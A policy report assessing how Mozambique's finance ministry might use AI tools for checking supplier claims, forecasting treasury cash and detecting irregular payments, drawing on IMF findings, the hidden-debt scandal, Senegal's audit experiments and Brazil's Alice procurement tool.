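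The IMF considers the debt unsustainable under current policies. In October 2026 the central bank warned that delays in paying domestic and foreign debt persisted and were making investors less willing to buy government securities, according to Executive Digest's *Banco de Moçambique diz que "persistem atrasos" no pagamento da dívida pública* (2026). allAfrica reported that talks on debt relief with members of the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, were at an advanced stage by early December. Debt relief from these governments can solve only part of the problem, because they held less than 5 per cent of the debt in the IMF's table for the end of 2024.

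AI would add little here. Loan contracts set the payment dates, so the ministry mainly needs a complete list of contracts. The delays also don't look like the result of forgotten dates, because the state evidently chose which creditors to pay first. By May 2026 it had repaid its whole debt to the IMF early, about €630 million, according to Lusa.

AI could be more useful for forecasting how much cash the treasury will have. The government projects debt service of 105.5 billion meticais in 2027, Lusa reported. A large debt payment in the same week as salaries can leave no money to pay suppliers. In September, President Daniel Chapo argued that before deciding how much to borrow, the state should know how much money it has, where it is and when it will need it, according to Lusa.

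The IMF found that large amounts of public money are held outside the single treasury account, and that some of the money inside it sits idle because rules tie it to particular purposes. It recommends that the government bring the outside accounts into the single account, relax these rules and automate the classification of revenue. Software could do this classification well, but a forecast based only on the single account would be incomplete until the government brings in the others.

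### The hidden debts of 2013–2014

In 2013 and 2014, three state-owned companies borrowed about two billion dollars from foreign lenders with state guarantees, which commit the state to pay if the companies cannot. The government did not ask parliament to approve the guarantees, and it concealed two of the three loans from the IMF and donors until 2016.

Mozambique still owed $897 million in mid-2026 on the bonds that came out of the scandal, allAfrica reported. According to the IMF, average growth fell from 7.9 per cent a year in 2000–2015 to 2.9 per cent since 2016, and foreign aid fell from about 10 per cent of GDP in 2016 to 6 per cent in 2023. The IMF dates the slowdown from the scandal, though the scandal cannot be responsible for all of these declines.

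An AI tool in the finance ministry would probably not have found the two secret loans. A guarantee is a signed document that leads to a treasury payment only if the company fails to pay. The lenders also sent most of the money directly to a foreign contractor rather than through the single treasury account, so e-SISTAFE would have had no transaction to flag.

One warning sign was public. The third company, Ematum, was new and had no record of fishing when it borrowed $850 million in 2013 by selling bonds to international investors to pay for a tuna fleet. Questioning that loan took someone willing to ask more than it took software. Officials might have found later clues by comparing customs records of the boats, or the companies' accounts, with the companies' income. But only officials, the companies, the contractor and the lenders knew the size and terms of the two secret loans.

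A public register of guarantees would be a better safeguard, with a law that makes any guarantee outside the register invalid. Lenders would then have a strong reason to check that the guarantee on their loan was registered. Auditors could also ask banks each year what the state and its companies owe. The IMF recommends stricter criteria and oversight for guarantees. More information is also available than before. According to Lusa, the Ministry of Finance reported that state-owned companies owed 37.3 billion meticais at the end of 2025.

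### Gas revenue

The Administrative Court could not trace $9 million of the about $33.6 million in gas taxes from Mozambique Rovuma Venture, a joint venture of ExxonMobil, Eni and the Chinese company CNPC.

Under the rules for the country's new sovereign wealth fund, 40 per cent of gas revenue goes to the fund and 60 per cent to the budget for the first 15 years. This split does not explain the gap, because it would have put about $20.2 million of the payment in the budget and $13.4 million in the fund, and the $24.6 million that the court confirmed in the budget matches neither figure. Louveira replied in October 2025 that a transitional account held $204.5 million in gas revenue while the treasury and the central bank finished an agreement on managing the fund, but she did not account for the missing $9 million. The two institutions signed the agreement in November, according to the IMF.

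The cause could be a transfer to another account, a difference in dates or exchange rates, or something more serious. An accountant could find it without AI, because there are few payers and payments, and each payment should leave a record at the company, the Tax Authority and the bank. The government could publish these records side by side every quarter.

Auditing the gas companies' costs is a better use of AI. The companies can recover certain costs from production before the state takes its full share, so inflated costs reduce public revenue for years. Fael, Cortez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governance in 2026*, a report for the watchdog CIP, that delays in these audits could permanently reduce the tax base. If the companies hand over their invoices, a language model could sort them and flag items for an auditor to check.

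### The government's case for digitisation

Chapo argued in June 2025 that digital services would reduce corruption "because there will be less contact between people", Lusa reported. He mentioned a portal for civil servants and a planned one for citizens. If a company can apply for a licence online, no clerk at a counter can ask for a bribe to speed up the application. The government is taking a similar approach to purchasing. Louveira said in October 2026 that it would phase out paper tenders, with the first centralised purchases planned for early 2027.

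This argument is plausible for small bribes between officials and the public, but much weaker for the problems above. Officials who add ghost workers to the payroll cooperate with one another, and the people behind the hidden debts dealt with banks and a contractor. Digital systems can leave better evidence of these schemes, but they do not remove the contact that makes them possible.

CIP and the IMF put more weight on institutions. Fael and colleagues acknowledge progress in digitising the administration, but write that poor law enforcement and weak institutions have prevented digitisation from controlling corruption. They cite Mozambique's four-point drop in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index for 2025, but the index measures opinions, so it is only weak evidence about one year of policy. More usefully, they warn that electronic and centralised purchasing may be more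 efficient but can also concentrate power in a few hands unless there are independent audits.

The IMF agrees that purchasing should be more transparent and wants the government to publish purchasing data promptly. It suggests centralising only strategic purchases and leaving routine ones to individual offices. It also wants an independent and well-funded audit court. In its December 2025 slides, the IMF had called the remaining challenges "enormous". If CIP is right about enforcement, an AI tool that flags suspicious payments will have little effect on corruption unless someone with the authority to act on the flags does so.

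### Which uses to try first

The ministry should enforce the rule on commitments before it buys any AI tool, because otherwise offices will keep creating bills that the tool cannot see. A register of guarantees and a quarterly comparison of gas payments are also cheap enough to start at once. Among the possible uses of AI, this order seems the most sensible:

1. **Checking supplier claims.** There are tens of thousands of them, many probably on paper, and fixed rules cannot read a scanned invoice. An official can correct a mistake before the state pays, and honest suppliers would benefit from faster decisions.
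2. **Forecasting the treasury's cash.** The treasury can compare each forecast with what happened a few weeks later, so it would soon learn whether the tool was any good. This ranks second because unrecorded bills and outside accounts would distort the forecasts at first.
3. **Comparing the payroll with other registers.** Simple rules can do most of this work, and the ministry could start with them even sooner. A statistical model should wait until inspectors have confirmed enough cases for it to learn from.
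4. **Choosing tax returns and shipments to inspect.** The possible revenue is large, and the government already plans to use AI in tax. But a bad model could repeatedly send inspectors to the same honest companies, and the authority would need good records of past inspections to build a better one.
5. **Sorting documents for audits of gas costs.** The sums at stake may be very large once the new projects start production. The work is specialised, however, and depends on records that the companies hold, so it is a poor place for the ministry to gain its first experience with AI.

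## Preparing the records, systems, staff and contracts

In August 2025 Américo Muchanga, the minister of communications and digital transformation, said public services were not making full use of digital technology because the government's information systems are isolated from one another, it lacks clear policies on the use of data, and it has too few people qualified to analyse and manage data. He also wanted the population to become better at using digital tools (UN Economic Commission for Africa, *Mozambique hosts data governance workshop to strengthen national digital capacity*, 2025).

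Offices enter many purchases in e-SISTAFE late or not at all. This is a more basic problem for the Ministry of Finance than unconnected databases, because connecting two databases does not help if neither has a record of the purchase.

### Recording purchases when they happen

The law requires officials to record the commitment, the verification and the payment as each one happens. In *Strategy for Restoring the Expenditure Chain and Improving Financial Programming*, an IMF report written in 2018, Helis, Horman and colleagues (2023) found that officials were not doing this because of the way the treasury had rationed cash since 2013. At the start of each week, the treasury told offices how much they could commit and spend that week. Offices kept contracts and invoices in their own ledgers until they had a limit, then entered the commitment and the verification together. Payment followed within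 four days.

Suppose a district education office ordered 500 desks in March and received them in April, but got no cash until July. An official would then enter the order, delivery and payment in a single week. e-SISTAFE would show that the supplier was paid within days, when it had actually waited three months. If CEDSIF built a forecasting model on these dates, the model would reflect when the treasury had cash, not when bills fell due.

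The names in the records can be wrong too. Helis and colleagues found that one person could enter several stages by using colleagues' passwords, although e-SISTAFE permanently displayed a message against doing so. The access controls that the 2021 PEFA assessment praised can show only whose login was used, so a tool that looks for suspicious pairs of officials could miss fraud by one official who also uses a colleague's login.

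Helis and colleagues judged that e-SISTAFE could already record each stage on time, so the software was not the main obstacle. They wanted the treasury to separate permission to order from the release of cash by telling offices each quarter how much they could commit. This limit could be a quarter of the year's budget, or less if revenue might fall short. e-SISTAFE could also print a commitment note to show a supplier that the state had reserved the money. Suppliers did not trust the note, because offices placed their orders outside the system and could print it only after registering a commitment. The IMF team wanted to make the note the only valid proof of an order.

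The plan called for a decree and the first training by the end of 2018, and for quarterly limits in 2019. In its 2026 country report, the IMF was still asking the government to establish separate stages, so the reform is evidently unfinished. There is no published figure for how many offices now record purchases on time. CEDSIF could calculate one from its own data by counting purchases with a commitment and a verification on the same day.

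Late entry has also changed how suppliers behave. By 2018, provinces and districts generally paid suppliers in advance, because suppliers feared that the state would not pay them later. When payment is made in advance, neither an official nor an AI tool would have a delivery note to compare with the invoice.

The IMF's figures roughly indicate how much the records miss. The IMF calculates the deficit from changes in the state's debt, deposits and arrears, and its table for 2025 includes "unidentified expenditure" of 1.4 per cent of GDP, or about 22 billion meticais. Some of this may be statistical error, but the total is more than the finance minister said the state owed suppliers at the end of that year.

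### One number for each supplier, employee and taxpayer

Once a purchase is in the system, a program has to be able to identify the supplier. In this invented example, an office has already paid the first invoice when the other two arrive.

| Supplier as typed | Invoice | Meticais | Tax number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Móveis Limpopo, Lda. | 117 | 2,000,000 | 400 000 017 |
| Moveis do Limpopo Limitada | 117 | 2,000,000 | 400 000 017 |
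| Móveis Lúrio, Lda. | 117 | 2,000,000 | 400 000 025 |

A fixed rule that stops a payment when the supplier's name and invoice number match an earlier one would let the second invoice through because the name is spelled differently, and the state would pay twice for the same desks. If CEDSIF matched invoices by number alone, the rule would also stop the third invoice, which comes from a different company that happens to use the same number. A rule that compares the tax number and the invoice number stops only the duplicate.

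Mozambique already has a suitable number in the NUIT, a single tax identification number that people can now obtain online through the government's new citizen portal, according to Portal do Governo de Moçambique. The share of supplier records in e-SISTAFE that contain a valid NUIT is not publicly known. The ministry should find out before it buys any tool, and e-SISTAFE should then reject new records without one.

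Old records need cleaning. A program can remove accents, short words such as "do" and endings such as "Lda." or "Limitada", which turns the first two names in the table into the same text. For misspellings, it can count how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. An official then decides whether the two records belong to the same company.

The official's decision is important because there are so many possible pairs. Comparing each of the 45,617 suppliers with claims against every other gives about 1.04 billion pairs. Even if the program wrongly matched only one pair in a million, it would produce about 1,000 false matches. CEDSIF could compare only suppliers in the same province or with the same bank account, which would reduce the number of pairs but might miss some real duplicates.

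The same problem exists for employees. The IMF lists separate systems for the staff register (e-CAF), the register of pensioners (e-CAP), wage payments (e-Folha) and tax (e-Tributação). A program could use a shared number to find people who draw both a salary and a pension, which may or may not be legal. Lusa reported that in February 2026 Muchanga announced a coming tender for a digital identity system, which could help with people who have no reliable number.

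A matching number does not prove that an employee exists, though. Orre quotes a commentator who alleges that an entire industry manipulates the payroll data centres where employees go for "proof of life". If officials there help to create a ghost worker, they can probably give that worker a number too.

### Connecting the systems

In March 2026 the government's spokesperson, Inocêncio Impissa, promised "a single database" for the public administration, according to allAfrica. By September the plan included an "interoperability portal" to connect the existing databases, which is more modest and probably better. Moving the payroll, the tax register and e-SISTAFE into one database would be a huge project, and a single break-in could expose all three.

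A connection can be limited to a few checks. When an official enters a supplier's NUIT, e-SISTAFE could retrieve the registered name from the tax system and confirm that the company is still active. It could then check with the bank that the account belongs to that company. The official would not need to see the supplier's tax returns. Muchanga has described a similar check in which banks would confirm a customer's identity directly with the state's civil identification system.

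The digital agency has the authority to make these connections and must manage digital infrastructure and promote cybersecurity, according to FAOLEX's *Decree No. 4/2026 creating the Public Agency for Digital Transformation and Innovation* (2026). By February 2026, the state had hired a company to create the interoperability system, but the portal had not been launched by late September. At that time, the commission that coordinates digital transformation expected to finish its operational plan, with costs and targets, within two to three months, allAfrica reported.

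CEDSIF itself has to fix the poor exchange of data between e-SISTAFE's modules, which CIP criticised in 2025, because the portal would not do so. One module covers purchasing and state assets, and would reserve money before an office publishes a tender. In 2017 CEDSIF, parts of the finance ministry, and the health and education ministries were testing it, and Helis and colleagues expected every ministry to have it by 2020. Orre reports that the EU is supporting a new upgrade of e-SISTAFE. Before paying for new modules, the finance ministry should check that the upgrade finishes this one.

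Institutions may also have reasons not to connect their systems. Orre describes many of them as data silos with little incentive to use common formats, and suggests that some officials fear better data would reveal inefficiency or corruption. Clear rules would make it harder for institutions to refuse requests for data. In August 2025 the government was drawing up a national policy and strategy on data governance. According to allAfrica, a data protection law was still a proposal in December 2026, so offices that share payroll or tax records may not know what they are allowed to share.

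### Keeping the results of audits

Audit reports kept only on paper can't be used to build a statistical model. The ministry has to link each audit result to the payment order in e-SISTAFE, with a note of what the auditor found and why the auditor chose that payment. It should also keep the cases in which nothing was wrong, because building the model requires both kinds.

The Administrative Court's decisions on contracts may be the largest collection of examples for training a model. But Helis and colleagues write that, for investment contracts, the court checks whether the contract followed the required procedure, not whether the purchase fits the budget. A model trained on these decisions might predict which contracts lack a document but miss a purchase of desks at twice the normal price if the file is complete.

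Audits after payment would be better evidence, but there seem to be fewer of them. The 2021 PEFA assessment listed external audit among the weakest areas, and Orre adds that follow-up is limited. The IMF criticises the lack of audited accounts for past years, though it welcomed the recent publication of those for 2024. Orre also reports a large backlog of tax disputes at the Administrative Court. Until the court decides, it is unclear whether the company or the inspector was right, so these cases should not go into a model as proven evasion.

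The check of supplier claims that the government announced in October is a good opportunity to collect examples of decisions. Inspectors will have to accept or reject tens of thousands of claims. If they record their reasons in a common format from the start, the ministry will have a useful collection in a year or two at little extra cost. Reconstructing the reasons later from paper files would be much harder.

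Inspectors should also check some payments at random. If one payment in 50 were irregular (an invented rate), a random check of 500 would find about ten. Ten cases are too few to build a model, but the check would show how common irregularities are among payments that nobody suspected.

### Finding people to run the tools

Mozambique's central finance institutions are stronger than its overall system. Orre says the finance ministry is among the ministries with the most technical capacity and finds good capacity in the Administrative Court. The Tax Authority gets a B for administrative capacity, on a scale from A to D, because donors have supported recruitment and training. But Orre gives a D for taxing the new gas industry, citing "a critical lack of competence and capacity".

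Capacity is lower in the offices that create the records. Orre finds that district governments and municipalities often lack the skills and incentives to manage funds transparently. In 2018 the finance authorities agreed that staff in spending offices did not know enough about how to carry out the budget. These staff need training in when to record a spending commitment more than training in AI.

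A small central team could do a lot. It would need people who know the e-SISTAFE data, analysts to build and test models, and inspectors with time to look into the results. It would also need someone who can judge a supplier's work, or the ministry would have to rely on the supplier's account of how well the tool performs. The government plans to limit hiring to cut its wage bill, so it will probably have to retrain existing staff and pay them enough to stop them leaving for banks or telephone companies. Recruitment is itself a risk at the Tax Authority, where Orre finds widespread political interference in appointments.

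Foreign specialists can help, but they tend to leave. Norway supports the ministry's management of gas revenue from 2024 to 2028 through a consultancy that makes frequent short visits and reviews documents from abroad. This arrangement can work for advice on a forecast, but it is less suitable for a tool that might stop a payment when no consultant is in Maputo.

### Building, buying or renting

The ministry could ask CEDSIF to build a tool, buy a finished product, or pay to use a commercial model over the internet.

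| | Cost | Control | Skills needed | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in CEDSIF | Mostly salaries; slow to start | High, since the state owns the code | Programmers and analysts who stay | On a few employees |
| Buy a product | Licence, adaptation and yearly support | Limited to the settings the supplier allows | Administrators and a good contract manager | High, especially if records are hard to export |
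| Rent a model | Low at first, then rises with use | Low, since the supplier can change or withdraw the model | Programmers to connect it and staff to check results | Moderate if CEDSIF can switch models |

Muchanga said in February 2026 that the state would set the architecture and rules and supervise the work, while private companies would develop the applications and build the data centres. He did not say whether this includes CEDSIF's work on e-SISTAFE. The World Bank finances most of the current digital projects, so the government can afford to buy systems that it may later struggle to maintain. Funding is also scattered among institutions and sources, which makes it easy for two institutions to buy the same thing.

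In *Technology is becoming the new backbone of fiscal transformation*, written for ECA, Shwehdy (2025) argues for more local control. The article reports that North African governments want to build their own digital tools instead of relying only on imported platforms. Shwehdy expects this to reduce long-run costs and improve security, but gives no figures. One of the article's main success stories is Egypt's electronic invoicing, which uses AI to check data, and two of its sources on Egypt are Microsoft case studies. A government can evidently use foreign technology and still call the system its own, so the contract terms probably matter more than where the software comes from.

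A mix of in-house and outside tools looks best for Mozambique. CEDSIF should write the duplicate-payment rules and match the supplier names itself, because this takes ordinary programming and a good knowledge of the records. It has little reason to develop its own language model to read invoices, since it can rent one or download an open model that anyone may run. It should hold off on a large finished product for detecting fraud until the records are good enough to test it.

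### Hosting at home or abroad

The Digital agency plans a government data centre and a government cloud called Cloud Gov, but neither was ready in September 2026. Domestic hosting would keep payroll and tax records under Mozambican law and let the tools work when international connections fail. With domestic hosting, the state would have to pay for computers, electricity, backups and security staff, even in months when it hardly used the tools. Foreign hosting is quicker to start and offers the strongest commercial models, but a foreign court or company could affect access to the records.

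Paying a foreign host could also be difficult. According to the IMF, companies report delays of several months in getting foreign currency, and the central bank has informally asked banks to prioritise essential imports such as fuel, food and medicines. The central bank disputes that there is a shortage. The ministry may get dollars more easily than private companies, but it has a record of paying suppliers late, and an AI company that has not been paid can switch off its service the same day.

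The ministry could use a foreign model for published tender notices and keep payroll, bank details and tax returns on servers in Mozambique. An open model on those servers may be less capable than the best commercial models, but reading a quantity from an invoice does not require the best model.

### How long a contract should run

A long fixed-price contract for AI would be a mistake because prices are falling so fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

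A three-year contract to use a model at $100,000 a year would cost the ministry $300,000. If prices kept falling at that rate, the same performance bought year by year would cost $100,000 in the first year, about $7,700 in the second and $600 in the third, or about $108,000 in total. The actual difference would probably be smaller, because the trend may slow and the ministry may want a better model each year. Connecting the tool, training staff and checking results will likely make up most of the bill, and they will not get cheaper nearly as fast.

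Pricing the model separately from the other work would therefore be sensible. The ministry could contract for support and connections for about three years, but review the model's price every year and have the option to replace the model. A completely new tender each year would be excessive, because many contracts need the Administrative Court's approval and staff would have to test every new model before relying on it. The contract should also give the state its test records, instructions and corrected data in a form that another supplier can use.

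### Whether to fix basic controls first

There is a strong case for delaying AI until the basic controls work. The reforms that the IMF team proposed in 2018 needed no AI, yet they remain incomplete eight years later. An AI tool would need the same few capable officials as those reforms and would use records with misleading dates. It could also give the government something to announce while offices went on ordering without commitments. President Chapo made a related point about digital services in October 2026, when he said that it is not enough to replace paper with a screen "if the bureaucracy stays the same", according to Portal do Governo de Moçambique's *PR EXIGE TRANSFORMAÇÃO DIGITAL CENTRADA NO CIDADÃO*.

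Supporters of an early start can cite the same eight years. If the ministry waits for perfect controls, it may wait until after the Strategy ends in 2035. Some tools can help repair the records now. A program can suggest which names refer to the same supplier, and a language model can copy figures from the invoices in an office's ledger so that an official can confirm them and enter them in e-SISTAFE. Neither tool needs years of reliable dates or past audit results. The ledgers would also show which offices are still ordering outside the system.

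The second argument is convincing for tools whose results an official can check against a document, but it does not justify a model that predicts payments or scores suppliers from records known to be wrong. Cleaning the records also has a limited effect if offices keep adding bad ones, so the treasury should start giving quarterly commitment limits at the same time. CEDSIF could then publish the share of purchases with a commitment dated before the invoice. The ministry could delay any model that depends on those dates until the share reaches a level set in advance, such as 90%.

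## Building and testing tools for irregular payments and cash forecasts

Inspectors can check only a small share of the state's payments, and a detection tool is meant to help them choose which ones. A forecasting tool should predict how much money the treasury will have and when. Either can work very well on the records its developers used to build it but fail on new ones, so the Ministry of Finance has to test it on payments or months that the developers did not use.

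### From a payment to a flag

The ministry would start by deciding what counts as irregular. A useful definition would cover problems that an inspector can confirm from documents or a visit, such as the state paying the same invoice twice, paying for goods that never arrived, or paying far more than the usual price. If the ministry instead counted every purchase with a late commitment, the tool would probably flag most purchases in the country.

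The definition also has to match what the law allows officials to act on. In one Indian state, machine-learning models accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell false invoices, but tax collections did not rise significantly. *Intelligent taxation and AI*, an overview by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, gives two reasons. The developers had trained the models on stand-ins for fraud that only partly matched the violations the tax authority could pursue, and the audit teams lacked the time and resources to follow up.

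CEDSIF would then choose the signals, which are facts about a payment that may suggest an irregularity. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a scoring formula for tax audits in Senegal that uses two kinds of signal. A discrepancy is a conflict between records about the same firm, such as when a company declares less turnover than customs records or state contracts imply. An anomaly is a value that is unusual compared with those of similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. The formula gives discrepancies more weight because an anomaly may only mean that a firm had a bad year.

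A simple score for the order of 500 school desks could work like this (the points are invented):

- The invoice is for 500 desks but the delivery note lists 400: five points.
- The supplier's bank account belongs to an employee of the education office: four points.
- The price is 20 per cent above the usual price in the province: one point.
- The supplier registered its company a month before the tender: one point.

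An order with a short delivery and a high price scores six. If the threshold is five, the tool flags the order and sends an inspector both reasons and the documents. An order with only a high price and a new company scores two and goes through.

Senegal's formula had ten indicators, four of which were discrepancies. It compared each firm with others of similar size in the same sector, scored each indicator from one to ten, and added up the weighted scores over four years.

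After the check, the inspector records whether the payment was irregular. The system also needs a separate mark for unchecked payments, so that CEDSIF does not later build a model that treats them as clean.

### Fixed rules, labelled cases and unusual patterns

The desk score is a set of fixed rules, since people chose both the signals and the points. Such rules find only schemes that someone anticipated, and a supplier who learns the threshold can stay just under it.

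A statistical model takes its weights from past payments that inspectors have labelled, so it needs many confirmed cases. *Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method* (2021) mentions a screening method for VAT in Taiwan that researchers evaluated with 3,780 confirmed cases of evasion. In Senegal, Bachas and colleagues had too few digitised audit results to rely on this approach. They tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but it predicted past evasion only about as well as the simple indicators and was much harder to interpret.

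Labelled cases also reflect the habits of the people who labelled them. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) reports on two models trained on evaders the authorities had already identified, and acknowledges that the results are biased towards the authorities' assumptions. One model flagged 149,921 taxpayers and the other 128,227, but only 43,650 taxpayers were on both lists. The study reasonably treats these as the more likely evaders, but models trained on the same cases can make the same mistakes.

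A program can search for unusual payments without labelled examples of fraud. If nearly every office pays between 3,500 and 4,500 meticais for a desk, the program can pick out the one that paid 9,000, even if no inspector has ever seen that kind of fraud. However, many unusual payments are honest, such as those for emergency repairs after a flood. The search can also miss fraud that is common or resembles ordinary spending. If half the districts inflate the price of desks by the same amount, the inflated price looks normal, and so do payments to a ghost worker on an ordinary salary.

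Mozambique should begin with fixed rules and add a search for unusual prices within narrow categories, such as school desks or printer paper. It can add a model that learns from labelled cases once the check of supplier claims has produced a few thousand recorded decisions.

### How many flags a team can check

Suppose the state makes 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are irregular, and a tool for detecting them has two settings. The loose setting catches 80 per cent of the irregular payments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The strict setting catches 50 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent.

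| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular payments flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Regular payments flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| Total flags | 5,750 | 995 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 14% | 50% |
| Recall (share of irregular payments flagged) | 80% | 50% |
| Irregular payments missed | 200 | 500 |

A team that can check 1,000 payments should use the strict setting. The team would check all 995 flagged payments and find 500 irregular ones. With the loose setting, checking 1,000 flagged payments at random would find about 139. Without any tool, checking 1,000 payments at random would find about ten.

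The team could also work down the loose list from the highest score. The top 995 would be the same payments that the strict setting flags, so ranking payments well is more useful than finding the perfect threshold. Irregular payments are much rarer further down the list, where the other 4,755 flags contain 300, or about one in 16. If the ministry doubled the team, the second thousand checks would find only about 63 more, assuming the 300 are evenly spread.

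Bulgaria's revenue agency has also had to narrow its lists. According to *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021), the agency's rules marked 15,000 tax returns a month as high-risk, further criteria cut these to 500, and audits then found 100 taxpayers involved in VAT fraud. The study proposes ranking taxpayers by their probability of fraud and listing the top 200.

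The ranking should also take into account the size of each payment. A payment of 100,000 meticais with a 50 per cent chance of being irregular puts 50,000 meticais at risk on average. A payment of five million with a 10 per cent chance puts 500,000 at risk, so an inspector should look at it first.

The strict setting misses half of the irregular payments, and in practice nobody would know which ones. About one in 200 of the 99,005 unflagged payments is irregular, so a random check of 100 would most likely find one or none. Checking 100 payments just below the threshold would find about six. The ministry should do some of both, because the missed payments are probably not a random sample of the irregular ones and may well be those with the most complete paperwork.

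Software suppliers often quote accuracy, the share of all payments that a tool classifies correctly. This measure is nearly useless here because a tool that flags nothing classifies about 99 per cent of payments correctly. The strict setting also achieves about 99 per cent, and the loose one about 95 per cent.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common irregular payments are. If only 100 of the 100,000 payments were irregular, the strict setting would produce about 550 flags, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, would be correct. Nobody has measured the true rate in Mozambique, so a supplier's figures from another country are weak evidence of how many flags would be correct there.

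### Two experiments in Senegal

Senegal has tested algorithms against officials in two large field experiments, with opposite results.

The first began in 2018 and concerned tax audits of companies. Inspectors chose half of the full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and the tax administration used the scoring formula to select the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, equal shares were selected by the inspectors and by using the formula, and the researchers picked the rest at random. Bachas and colleagues give both 10 and 20 per cent as the random share. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres.

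*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that tax audits selected by a formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by tax inspectors, and detected 47 per cent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

Other figures for the same experiment still circulate. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* gives 18 points and 89 per cent, while the 2022 version, which used partial data, found no significant difference in the payments inspectors demanded. The figures to use are 17 and 47. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the paper for the World Bank, in a report also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. They reran the code on the restricted data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text.

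Several factors may explain the result. Inspectors could put off the cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets marked these as "New methods" and neither their pay nor their careers depended on finishing them. Inspectors also preferred large firms, where there is more tax to recover, whereas the formula treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk. Finally, only about 28 per cent of taxpayers appeared in third-party data such as customs records. In the 2022 analysis, the formula was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion among those firms and less likely among the others.

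Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a more sophisticated model using machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, citing the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

The second experiment concerned property tax in Dakar, Senegal. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties into two groups. In one group, officials valued each property using their own judgement. In the other, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite images and features that officials recorded on site. The researchers compared the results with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

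The algorithm reduced the gap between the assessed value and the market value by 45 per cent. A version that used no information from officials reduced it by 56 per cent, because officials had entered some features wrongly. Officials tended to undervalue expensive properties. They did the same when the researchers showed them photographs and they had nothing to gain, so Knebelmann and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge rather than collusion. Officials did somewhat better than the algorithm only for the cheapest fifth of properties, which the algorithm more often overvalued.

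The two experiments differed most in what the developers knew beforehand. The property team had 4,916 valuations by assessors to build its algorithm from, and tested it on properties it had left out. The audit team had nothing comparable, because nobody knows how much tax a firm has evaded until someone audits it. Another difference is that tax inspectors are highly skilled, while the field officials had little idea what an expensive house was worth.

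Irregular payments are closer to the audit case. The ministry could make them more like the property case by paying for a thorough check of a few thousand payments, some picked at random, to establish which are irregular before anyone builds a model.

### Procurement screening in Brazil

Brazil has the longest relevant experience with public purchases. Its comptroller's office, CGU, built a tool called Alice in 2014, and the federal audit court, TCU, joined the work in 2016. *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes CGU's version, which downloads about 500 tenders a day from the state's purchasing websites and runs 37 automated tests. Some tests search the text for clauses that shut out competitors. Others look up the supplier in government databases, such as the list of banned companies, or compare prices with past purchases. Auditors then confirm or reject the alerts, and CGU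 switches off the tests that perform worst.

Many of the alerts arrive before the office has chosen a supplier, so it can still correct the tender. Borges and colleagues write that an audit based on an alert can take as little as eight days, while a conventional audit takes 400 on average.

In 2023, Alice analysed 190,923 purchases, which led to only 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases, according to the OECD's *Robot Alice*. The audits covered purchases worth 27 billion reais, but this figure does not show how much money they saved.

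The only published check of Alice's precision, Dantas and Martins's *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, covers only 17 alerts from 2021 about three state technology companies, chosen because the data were easy to get. Dantas and Martins counted four alerts as valid, or 23.5 per cent. The true figure could be somewhat different, because one of those four was still under review and one tender appears twice in the list.

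Even so, the alerts seem to have been worth checking. Dantas and Martins report savings of 18.4 million reais, equal to about 60 years of an auditor's salary. Around 90 per cent of that came from a single tender for a data centre. An auditor generally spends up to seven working days on an alert, so the 13 false alerts would take up to about 91 working days. A tool with low precision can save more than it costs if checks are quick and a few alerts lead to large savings.

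TCU's own results look better but are harder to interpret. In 2022–23 its auditors used Alice to help review 95 tender notices for information technology. Offices revoked or suspended 26 of them, and TCU's *Acompanhamento de aquisições de bens e serviços de TI* (2023) puts the savings at 282.5 million reais. In the following cycle the auditors reviewed 196 notices, and offices revoked or suspended 61. TCU's next report on these purchases puts the benefit at about 310 million reais. Neither review had a comparison group, and offices might have corrected some of the tenders anyway. In the first cycle the auditors also sent 42 messages and held 21 meetings, so the savings cannot all be attributed to Alice.

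In a master's dissertation, Menezes (2022) traced individual tenders behind TCU's earlier claims about Alice, and some of the claims look inflated. When an army artillery unit cancelled a furniture tender, TCU counted the whole budget of 23.6 million reais as protected, although the unit may still have needed the furniture. TCU also claimed to have protected 4.5 million reais on a university maintenance tender that had an estimated value of 500,000 reais and no recorded change.

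Another case in the dissertation suggests a better way to count savings. After an alert, a federal education institute revoked a software tender worth 45.4 million reais and advertised the same work again for 32.5 million, so the saving was at most about 13 million. If Mozambique's ministry adopts a similar tool, it should count only the difference between the first price and what the state finally pays for the same goods. It is unclear whether newer totals, such as the 2.98 billion reais in benefits to which Alice contributed, according to CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025*, are counted this way.

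TCU is now testing a version based on language models. TCU's slides on the pilot, *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), describe three agents. One sorts purchases into categories and picks the features that affect price, such as a computer's memory. Another compares each item with similar purchases and explains any difference in price. The third reviews the categories every week, and a person must approve its changes. In November 2025, eight audit bodies and departments were taking part.

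One TCU department using the pilot reported that it could do four investigations in three hours instead of one, but TCU was still collecting users' feedback informally. The slides also give a "success rate" of 70 to 75 per cent, but one of them gives the same figure for reading text from documents, so it should not be treated as a measure of precision. Newer models can probably read poor scans better.

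Each organisation in the pilot sets a minimum value for the purchases it wants analysed. TCU suggests about 10,000 reais for organisations with many investigators and a million for those with few, the same trade-off as between the loose and strict settings.

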